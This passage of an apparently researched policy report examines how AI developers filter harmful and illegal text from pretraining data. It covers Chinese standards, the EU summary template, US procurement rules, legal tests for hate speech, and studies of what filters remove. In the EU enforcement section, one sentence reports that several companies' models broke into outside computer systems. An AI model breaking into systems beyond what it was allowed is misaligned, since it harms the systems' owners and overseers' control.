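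Both standards also restrict where text comes from. A company that uses foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, though neither standard gives a figure. The companion standard applies this requirement to each batch used in training. According to CSET, "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The requirement can still influence what a model learns, because text published in mainland China has already passed through the country's internet censorship.

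Official organisations supply some of that domestic text. The Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body supervised by the internet regulator, released a Chinese Internet Basic Corpus in 2023. In *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026), the translator David Cowhig suggests that the compilers of version 4.0, announced in September 2026, may have removed politically suspect material. This is plausible but unproven. Chinese developers also have an ordinary reason to want such a corpus, since Common Crawl contains far more English than Chinese.

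### How binding the Chinese standards are

The T in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies can in principle decline to follow. In practice the main standard is harder to ignore because, according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 regulation requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering such services. A company that used a different taxonomy would presumably have to persuade officials that the taxonomy was just as strict.

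Many of the companies that have to file also helped write the standard. Its 41 drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as universities, a national cybersecurity centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud also worked on the companion standard, but DeepSeek did not. These companies know how filters work, which may explain why the standard sets numerical limits that engineers can test. None of the 41 organisations represents women, ethnic minorities or any other group that the discrimination categories protect.

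CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Enforcement is also doubtful because assessors rely on the companies' own records. To check the 5 percent rule, an assessor selects a tenth of a company's records and looks at the percentages in them. The standard does not require companies to publish those records, their keywords or the results of the final checks, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's filter removes more criticism of the government than Baidu's, or whether either company protects the groups on the list.

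### The European Union's public summaries

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose AI model they release in the EU, including free and open-source models. Companies have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued in July 2025. They have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rule began.

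Most of the template concerns where data came from. A large company must list the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled, by amount of content, and a small one can list fewer. The list covers only domains whose content the company used in training, so a reader could learn that one newspaper's website was included, but not that a filter had removed another's entirely.

The template covers filtering in Section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content". The section has one box, where a company gives a general description of the measures, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers, that it used to avoid or remove content illegal under EU law. The template calls such measures "advisable" if the data is likely to include illegal material. It mentions child sexual abuse, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work, but not hate speech.

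Section 3.2 therefore does not cover most of the filters described in this report. Insults, obscenities and most demeaning remarks about a group are lawful in the EU, so a company that removes them does not have to report it in that section. The template also excludes data selection meant to improve a model's abilities, and this exclusion seems to cover quality classifiers like the one used for Olmo 3. It is unclear whether companies must report removing incitement to racial or religious hatred. An EU decision requires every member state to make such incitement a crime, but the offences themselves are in national law, and the template has no guidance on whether that counts as illegal "under Union law".

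An earlier version of the template would have revealed much more. In January 2025, the European AI Office presented its plans to companies and other interested parties. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), included a section on "unwanted content", in which companies would have had to describe the content they considered unwanted and list their measures against it. A company that filtered out profanity, or criticism of some government, would have had to disclose that. The final template replaced "unwanted" with "illegal", which removed the requirement for companies to disclose their own definition of harm.

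The published documents do not give a reason for this change. AI companies had told the AI Office that they opposed disclosing specific data treatment processes, and the European Commission says it wanted to protect confidential details of how they curate data. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for keeping a threshold or a classifier secret, but a much weaker one for not naming the categories, since companies such as Meta already publish detailed lists of what they remove from their social networks. A company can still describe its wider filtering in an optional box at the end of the template.

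A separate EU rule will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The EU has postponed this rule to December 2027 for most such systems. The rule does not specify what text a general language model may learn from.

### What companies have published in Europe

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, which the company had not labelled as the required summary. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and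 usefulness (whether readers could find and understand it).

The scores below are for the part of each document that covers both copyright and the removal of illegal content.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | 100% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 99% | 71% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 92% | 100% |
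| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 52% | 0% |

These scores show that small developers can complete the form well, which weakens the argument that it is too burdensome for large ones. They show less about filters, because Blankvoort and colleagues measured how well each developer answered the template's questions, and the template asks only for a general description of measures against illegal content. A developer could earn full marks without explaining which groups its filter protects or how it distinguishes hatred from a news report about hatred. The study also tested the scoring system on very few documents, one of them for an image generator trained on licensed data.

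The European Commission could not yet fine the large companies in January. It gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026 and can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a company has completed the template correctly, but it will not search the training data for particular works.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The office also opened a complaints channel. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and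 Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions questions about harm taxonomies or pretraining filters, which is unsurprising after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside computer systems. Staff are also scarce. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new powers began. Section 3.2 does not require a definition, so even a much larger team could not use it to demand one.

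### American purchasing rules

The US government has no national taxonomy for training data and does not generally require companies to disclose how they filter it. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas. Its main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

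The order says that developers must not intentionally "encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It does not prohibit or require any kind of training text. A developer that removed racial slurs from its corpus would not obviously break the rule, because the order doesn't treat every choice about data as an ideological judgment. The case would be less clear if a developer's taxonomy classed articles opposing medical treatment for transgender children as hateful and the developer removed them for that reason.

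The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued guidance in December 2025. Agencies must obtain basic documents from a seller, including its rules for acceptable use and a summary of the model, system or data. They also need a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more detail can ask about pretraining and later training, among other things, but the guidance sets no limit on what training data may contain. Both documents also discourage agencies from demanding sensitive technical information.

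The order could still influence filters. Its contract terms can make a company pay the cost of removing a model that breaks the principles, so a cautious company might drop a contested category from its taxonomy. Because pretraining is so expensive, the company would be unlikely to train a second model for everyone else, and a change made for one customer would affect users around the world. No public evidence shows that a company has changed a pretraining filter for this reason, and changing the model's instructions or later training would be far cheaper.

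Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems they offer to Californians. Developers must state in the summary whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. Unlike Section 3.2 of the EU template, this requirement covers the removal of lawful text, but a developer might respond with a sentence as vague as Google's on Gemma. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and violate the company's freedom of speech.

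## What is lost between a legal test and a text classifier

The Chinese standards and the EU's template both treat illegality as a reason to keep text out of training data. The reasoning seems to be that a company shouldn't train a model on text that nobody may publish. This depends on several premises, some of which fail for documents that most people would want a model to learn from.

### From unlawful speech to unsuitable training data

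Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing this text is unlawful.
2. The law forbids publication because the text can harm its readers or the people it describes.
3. A model trained on the text is likely to cause similar harm.
4. Removing the text from the training data would prevent that harm, and the benefit would outweigh the loss.
5. The developer should therefore remove the text.

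The first difficulty is the word "unlawful", because whether words are a crime often depends on circumstances that a corpus usually doesn't contain. A court convicts a person for addressing certain words to an audience, and someone else can often repeat the same words lawfully. The *Public Order Act 1986* exempts fair and accurate reports of public court hearings from its offences of stirring up hatred, if the reports appear at the time. Germany exempts teaching, research and news reporting from several of the offences in section 130.

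The premise about harm suits some laws better than others. Laws against incitement exist mainly because listeners may act on what they hear, and a language model is not that kind of listener. The majority in *Keegstra* also worried about humiliation. That concern applies more easily to language models, since a chatbot that repeats an insult can humiliate the person using it. Most developers outside Thailand would deny that the country's law on insulting the king prevents any harm.

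Whether a model would cause similar harm depends on how training affects it, and a statute is not evidence of that. A model trained on hateful text might produce more of it, become better at recognising it, or both.

The argument for filtering does not depend on a claim about harm where the law forbids possessing a text as well as publishing it. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000, for example, makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document likely to be useful to a terrorist. A developer who stores such a document could break the law whatever the model learns from it. Hate speech laws mostly concern publication, so this reasoning rarely applies to them.

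The judgment in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* reproduces the Klan leader's threats and some of the racist remarks at his rally. The Supreme Court published it lawfully, so the argument for removing unlawful text does not apply to it. A model trained without the judgment could hardly explain the limits of American free speech, because the case set them.

An archive of RTLM broadcasts is harder to judge. In 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the station, of direct and public incitement to commit genocide. A transcript can run for pages without commentary, so a model would learn from the propaganda much as listeners heard it. But the transcripts also record how the station used words like "cockroaches" for Tutsis, and a model needs such examples to recognise the same language elsewhere. A developer could keep the archive and attach an explanation to each transcript,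 much as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* attached reflections to harmful pages. Removing the archive might still be reasonable, but because of what a model would learn from the transcripts, not because the broadcasts were criminal in 1994.

A victim's testimony is the clearest case for keeping text that contains abuse. A woman who describes an attack may repeat every slur her attacker used, and deleting her account silences the person the law is supposed to protect. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of how this can happen. Its system finds sentences that portray a protected group negatively, so that a developer can remove some of them and balance the data. A sentence reporting that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone would be a candidate for removal.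 The system classes it as negative about white people, which is accurate in a sense, but the sentence records a racist attack.

Supporters of filtering can reply that a good taxonomy would exempt such documents, as Microsoft's "topical" label is meant to do. This is right in principle, but most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported a harm. An exemption can also be abused. Gligorić and colleagues warn that if systems exempt replies to hateful speech, harmful text written as a reply may get through, and that people sometimes use such replies to harass political opponents.

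### Which Rabat factors a text contains

A developer who accepts the argument still has to find the unlawful text. The six factors in the Rabat plan were designed for courts, which can call witnesses. A pretraining filter usually has only the text of a page and perhaps its URL.

A text classifier has little of the context that a legal test can take into account. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in law or criminology to judge hateful tweets, one of which read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two did not think the call for deportation necessarily had a racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the implied reference to the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable.

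Sometimes the missing context is a fact about the whole country. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) discusses a post saying that "German potatoes", a slur for ethnic Germans, deserve to be wiped out. The post meets two of the requirements of section 130 because it calls for violence against a protected group. But von Cossel concludes that it is not a crime under that section, because Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion, so the post is not capable of disturbing the public peace. The same sentence about a small minority could well be a crime. A large language model may have learned enough about Germany to make this distinction, but a fastText classifier relies mainly on the words in the post.

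A byline may identify the speaker, but the page rarely shows how much influence that person has over the audience. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), a guide to writing task-specific definitions, recommends considering the speaker's characteristics and the target group's social status. Labellers can do this only if they have that information, and most datasets consist of short posts without it.

Intent is partly visible in text. "Burn it down tonight" is good evidence of what its writer wants. Courts also infer intent from words, but they can look at conduct too. The case against Keegstra included years of lessons and what he expected pupils to write in exams, which revealed much more about his intent than a single page of his notes would have.

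A text classifier handles content and form best, since directness, insults and calls for action are all in the words. It can still miss irony and allusion. One classifier failed to flag a chant about building a metro from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, which contains no insult or explicit threat.

A classifier can tell almost nothing about extent, because a page does not show how many people read it. A developer could count copies of a text across the web, but most pipelines delete duplicates, after which a leaflet that appeared on 10,000 sites looks the same as one that appeared on a single site. A classifier can't judge the likelihood of harm from the page at all, because that depends on the audience and on what was happening around them.

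A text classifier therefore has good evidence for one factor, some for intent, and only traces of the speaker, context and extent. Developers could add dates, authors and audience figures, but for billions of old pages much of this information no longer exists. Even with better information, the Rabat factors would serve a different purpose from a filter. They help a judge decide whether to punish someone for what he said to a particular audience, whereas the people a filter might protect are a model's future users.

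A judge can also choose between prison, a fine and an acquittal, but most filters can only keep a document or remove it. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) describes the Rabat test as part of an approach that treats hate speech as a spectrum and encourages responses that fit its severity.

### Turning an offence into yes-or-no questions

Lawyers divide an offence into elements and check each in turn, and several research teams have tried to label text the same way. *xList-Hate* (2026) reduces laws and platform policies to a checklist. A text meets its two core conditions if it targets people because of a protected characteristic and expresses hostility towards them. Further questions help measure severity.

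In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) turned the 2008 EU Framework Decision into a decision tree for labelling posts. The label depends on whether a post targets a protected group or one of its members, and whether it incites hatred or violence. They left out conditions that member states may add, such as a disturbance of public order. The Framework Decision's text was not enough to write labelling instructions because it doesn't define incitement to hatred in detail, so they took the definition from German case law.

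The first test of the approach used 156 invented posts, because German prosecutors would have had to investigate any real post that broke the law. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who received only the text of section 130 agreed very little, but those who followed the decision tree agreed more and came closer to the prosecutors.

The results on a larger collection were less encouraging. Two laypeople labelled about 1,000 German posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. The laypeople had a Cohen's kappa of 0.33 on whether a post was punishable (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The lawyer's kappa was 0.43 with one of them and 0.37 with the other. They agreed fairly well about incitement to violence and least about incitement to hatred, the element closest to what people usually mean by hate speech. On that element, the laypeople's kappa was only 0.11, and the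 lawyer's kappa with one of them was zero.

Only 40 posts were punishable according to the final labels, and roughly half of those were made up. Of 425 real tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting, fewer than 1 percent were punishable, so a developer who used the older labels to find illegal speech would almost always be wrong.

The classifier trained on this collection reached an F1 score of 0.39 when it predicted punishability directly, and 0.42 when it predicted the elements separately and combined them. It did well on violence (0.72) and very badly on hatred (0.11), though it had only 14 examples of hatred to learn from. In one of its errors, it marked as punishable a post demanding that gay men be castrated and locked up, even though the EU decision doesn't protect sexual orientation.

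*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) used eleven definitions from Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial or territorial human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled posts from existing datasets, with at least three students reading each post and the majority deciding its label. They found that 22 of 488 posts violated at least one definition, and they could not decide about another 28.

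These labels differed sharply from the older ones. In 20 posts from a dataset of implicit hate speech, the original labellers had marked nine as hateful, but the law students found no violations. In one of them, the writer asked why anyone would lend money to a person who could be deported at any time. Luo and colleagues call this discrimination but not hate speech. In 20 posts from another dataset, the law students found ten violations where the original labellers had found eight, even though the legal standard was stricter.

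GPT-4, the best model tested, had an average F1 score of 41 out of 100 across the three possible answers on the basic task. Random guessing scored 23. GPT-4 also gave poor reasons, such as citing the ban on advocating genocide when the text was a crude joke that treated women as objects. Newer models should do better, but using a model's labels without checking them is risky if it can give bad explanations even for correct labels.

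It is unclear how much law a model's instructions should include. Florian Ludwig, Torsten Zesch and Frederike Zufall tested this in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025) by having models assess 150 posts under section 130. Some prompts contained only the title of the offence, others contained the statute, and the most detailed divided the offence into smaller tasks. Models given more abstract prompts did better than those given concrete legal information. All fell well short of legal experts and could barely match laypeople who used the decision tree.

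Von Cossel got much better results by having ordinary software make the final decision than by asking a language model whether a post was punishable. A legal researcher drew section 130(1) as a logic tree, the model answered a separate question for each element, and the software combined the answers. The researcher needed about three hours to build the tree and another four or five to refine it. Von Cossel compared the two methods on the 868 posts from Zufall's collection where both laypeople had agreed.

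| Model | Simple question: precision | Simple question: recall | Logic tree: precision | Logic tree: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

When asked the simple question, every model caught nearly all the punishable posts, but around two-thirds of the posts it flagged were lawful. Von Cossel attributes this to models learning to detect offensiveness, which is far more common than illegality. In one German dataset, toxic labels outnumber illegal ones by about nine to one. Most models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes just for mentioning it, although a different part of section 130 covers denial. Giving the models long legal explanations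 without the logic tree did not reliably help.

The improvement for the first three models is large, but there are reasons for caution. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company that developed the method. Leaving out the posts on which laypeople disagreed made the test easier. On a small set labelled by a lawyer, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.62. The reference labels also omit the public peace requirement, so high agreement with them can't show that a model judges that element correctly. The same tree gave very different results with different models, and GPT-5 mini missed 86 percent of the punishable posts.

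Insult and defamation pose a further problem because their legality can depend on whether a claim is true. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) worked with 3,263 German tweets that other researchers had labelled under these laws. The labelling scheme leaves a tweet undecided if it makes a damaging factual claim, since a court would need evidence from outside the text. Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided cases as not punishable, which gives the writer the benefit of the doubt. That rule is sound for a criminal court, but a filter that followed it would keep a malicious lie about someone and could remove an insulting opinion.

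The most accurate of the four open models that Gnadt's team prompted caught 74 percent of the criminally relevant tweets, but more than half the tweets it flagged were lawful. The best setups for the other models missed between 26 and 57 percent. Unlike Ludwig and colleagues, Gnadt's team found that detailed legal instructions usually helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 (the average of its F1 scores for lawful and unlawful tweets) when the prompt named the offences, but 0.72 when it received the six legal questions separately, with examples. A crude program that copied the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.64. The open models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so they may be capable of better results. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such systems to select posts for human review, but no developer could afford to have people review every flagged page in a web corpus.

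### How much labellers disagree

Legal training reduces disagreement but does not end it. Korre's three experts judged 100 tweets that other people had already labelled as hateful towards women or immigrants, under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Average agreement was 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law, but only 0.19 for Greek law. All three experts considered four tweets prosecutable under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under British law. The results varied between countries partly because the laws protect different groups, and the Italian law does not cover gender.

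The work was also slow. Each expert spent about three hours studying the laws and seven hours judging the tweets. At that speed, one person would need 70 million hours to judge a billion documents, so developers will always depend on classifiers trained on a small number of labelled examples.

Most labellers are not lawyers, and their backgrounds affect their answers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were other tweets. Labellers who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some of the original labels came from unfamiliarity with the dialect, a problem that better instructions can reduce.

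Labellers' political attitudes are harder to correct for than their unfamiliarity with a word, because instructions can explain the word but are unlikely to change what labellers think of the people who use it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that conservative labellers, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

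People from different countries can label the same text differently even when they all read English. For the CREHate dataset (2024), Nayeon Lee and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same posts. Labels from all five countries agreed on only 56 percent of the posts, and those from the two countries furthest apart differed on 26 percent. Differences over sarcasm and divisive political subjects explained much of the disagreement. D3CODE (2024), by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, collected judgements from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries and also found substantial regional differences. These were related to the labellers' moral values, such as the importance they gave to authority or purity.

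Dataset builders usually settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote, so the labels depend on who the labellers are. If one labeller in ten belongs to the group that a post insults, the other nine can outvote that person every time, and the finished dataset will not record the disagreement. Korre and colleagues instead kept four grades, from "prosecutable" to "not prosecutable", according to how many experts agreed. A developer could use such grades to remove only text that nearly every labeller considers harmful. But someone still has to choose the labellers, and a group from one country can all agree about a post that people elsewhere would judge differently.

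### Whose judgements language models reproduce

Using a language model as the labeller makes labels cheaper and more consistent, but consistency can hide a narrow point of view. In *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy and colleagues compared datasets and models, including GPT-4 and Perspective, with the judgements of 1,096 people from 87 countries. On hate speech and social acceptability, the datasets and models agreed most with people from Western, English-speaking countries and people with more education. The CREHate study likewise found that the language models it tested tended to match labels from the mainly white English-speaking countries better than labels from Singapore or South Africa.

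Both studies show that a model's label is not neutral, so a developer who wants to serve people in Singapore should check the labels with people there. The studies don't show that a model copies one population exactly. They also don't establish how the newest models behave, because they tested models from 2023 or early 2024.

A small classifier can inherit bias from the larger model that labels its training data. Udagawa and colleagues used two versions of Mixtral, an open model from a French company, to label sentences from Common Crawl, then trained smaller models to imitate the labels. One task was to decide whether a word such as "blind" referred to a person's disability or to something else, such as a blind date. Agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, both among people and between people and the models, so the models did about as well as people on a task that is simpler than judging hatred.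 Another task was to decide whether a sentence portrays a group positively or negatively. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier for this task depends on Mixtral's judgements, which may be biased, and suggest collecting judgements from a varied group of people or models.

Changing the labelling model can affect a filter as much as changing the law. Mendu and colleagues tuned a prompt for GPT-4o, which found 79 percent of the toxic pages in their test set. Given the same prompt, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model found only 3 percent. A developer who switched to a cheaper labeller but kept the same written taxonomy could end up with a very different filter.

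Machine labels can also make a classifier worse. Korre and colleagues used Qwen2, a model from Alibaba, to label more tweets as prosecutable or not, then trained four smaller models on the results. The smaller models learned Qwen2's interpretation of the law, and all four made larger errors on the expert-labelled tweets than when they were trained on the experts' labels.

### Why most removals can be mistakes

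Suppose a developer solves most of these problems and builds a filter that catches 80 percent of harmful documents and wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless ones. Because harmless documents vastly outnumber harmful ones, the filter would still wrongly flag a large number of documents.

In a corpus of 1 billion documents, of which 1 percent are harmful, a filter that catches 80 percent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones would remove 8 million harmful documents and 19.8 million harmless ones, so about 71 percent of its removals would be mistakes. In general, the mistaken share of removals is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*], where *b* is the share of documents that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate. To reduce the mistaken share to 50 percent in this example, the developer would have to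 cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.8 percent.

The filter may still be worth using. It reduces the harmful share of the corpus from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent and removes only 2 percent of the harmless text. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss if the harmless text removed is much like the text that remains.

False alarms are often more common on some subjects than others. If 10 million documents mention a particular minority, the filter might wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones, perhaps because its training examples often included the group's name in insults.

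| | All documents, 2% false alarms | Documents mentioning the minority, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful and removed | 8,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Harmless and removed | 19,800,000 | 990,000 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 71% | 93% |

Harmful text might be more common among pages that mention the minority. If 5 percent of those pages were harmful instead of 1 percent, the share of removed pages that were harmless would fall to about 70 percent. But the filter would still remove a tenth of the harmless text about the group, including its news, recipes and family histories.

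The share of removals that are mistakes depends heavily on how much harmful text there is. Mendu and colleagues estimate that between 2.1 and 4.1 percent of pages in the web collections they examined are toxic in at least one of their five categories. With the same 80 percent detection rate and 2 percent false alarm rate, mistakes would make up 54 percent of removals at the lower estimate and 37 percent at the higher one. For hate and violence alone, which they found on about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl pages, the figure would be 93 percent. A filter aimed only at illegal hate speech would have even fewer pages to detect.

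For the same reason, precision measured on a test set can be misleading. HarmFormer's precision of 0.59 for hate and violence comes from a sample that left out most safe pages, so it would probably be lower on the ordinary web. Von Cossel's best result, a precision of 0.86, has the same limitation. The published scores imply that the system wrongly flagged a little over 1 percent of the lawful posts. At that rate, if 0.2 percent of web pages were hateful, more than four in five removals would be mistakes. The real share might be lower, since recipes and football results are easier to classify than angry posts about refugees.

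An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. In the minority example, if the rate for the group's 10 million documents rises from 2 to 10 percent, the rate for the whole corpus rises only to about 2.1 percent. A developer would have to measure the errors on that group's documents separately to notice the difference.

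## What filtering removes and how it changes the model

Researchers have run real filters on web pages and counted what the filters removed. Others have trained models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared the results.

### What C4's word list removed

Google published the scripts for building C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus so that others could examine it. They also built a second version without the filter that deletes every page containing a word from Shutterstock's list.

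The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest. Longer pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough to trigger the rule.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69 percent of pages could still include harmful ones, because the groups reflect subject rather than tone. An abusive rant about an election, for example, would have been grouped with the political pages.

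Filtering was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and judged that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most pages in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but a substantial minority were not.

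The largest differences were between dialects. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data estimated each page's dialect. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English.

These categories are rough. A tool trained on tweets may label a web page African American English partly because the page is informal or contains swear words, and the list removes pages for some of the same words. The list also explains only part of the dialect's scarcity in C4. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the finished corpus and, judging from the removal rate, only about 0.11 percent before the list was applied. Most of the scarcity therefore came from the web, the earlier filters or the dialect tool itself.

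### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages. Their software looked for people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to find each person's gender and origin. They divided the people into "Western" and "post-colonial", counting minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial. An average sample contained 128,000 mentions. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

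| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
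| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at almost twice the rate for Western men, but the effect on the whole corpus was small. Women's share of all mentions fell from 21.5 to 21.2 percent, slightly worsening an imbalance that already existed on the web. The OpenWebText quality filter raised women's share to 24.7 percent, but only because it discarded a third of the mentions of women and an even larger share of the mentions of men.

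Part of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this kind of removal isn't necessarily bad. Other matches are harder to defend, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hateful terms.

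The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 percent of any group's mentions, but they differed in which sentences they removed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

The quality filters were no substitute for harm filters. The filter based on OpenWebText kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text afterwards. Books may help explain this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that the books in one large corpus scored unusually high for quality and also for profanity and sexual content.

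Counting names this way covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also searched for words such as "transgender" and for nationalities. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5 percent for people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men.

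These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. They measure how often the word list was among the filters that flagged a sentence, not how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. In the same set, Dolma's classifier flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about others (20.5 against 23 percent).

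Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged, including a sentence on how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had marked for removal. This figure is close to the previous section's estimate for rare kinds of harm. But the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the share of mistakes in a normal corpus could be quite different.

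### How a filter changed the pictures DALL·E 2 drew

The best-documented case of a developer tracing a filter's effect from the data to the model is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI system that generated images from written descriptions and was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data. OpenAI set the filter thresholds low enough to catch nearly all of these images. This removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

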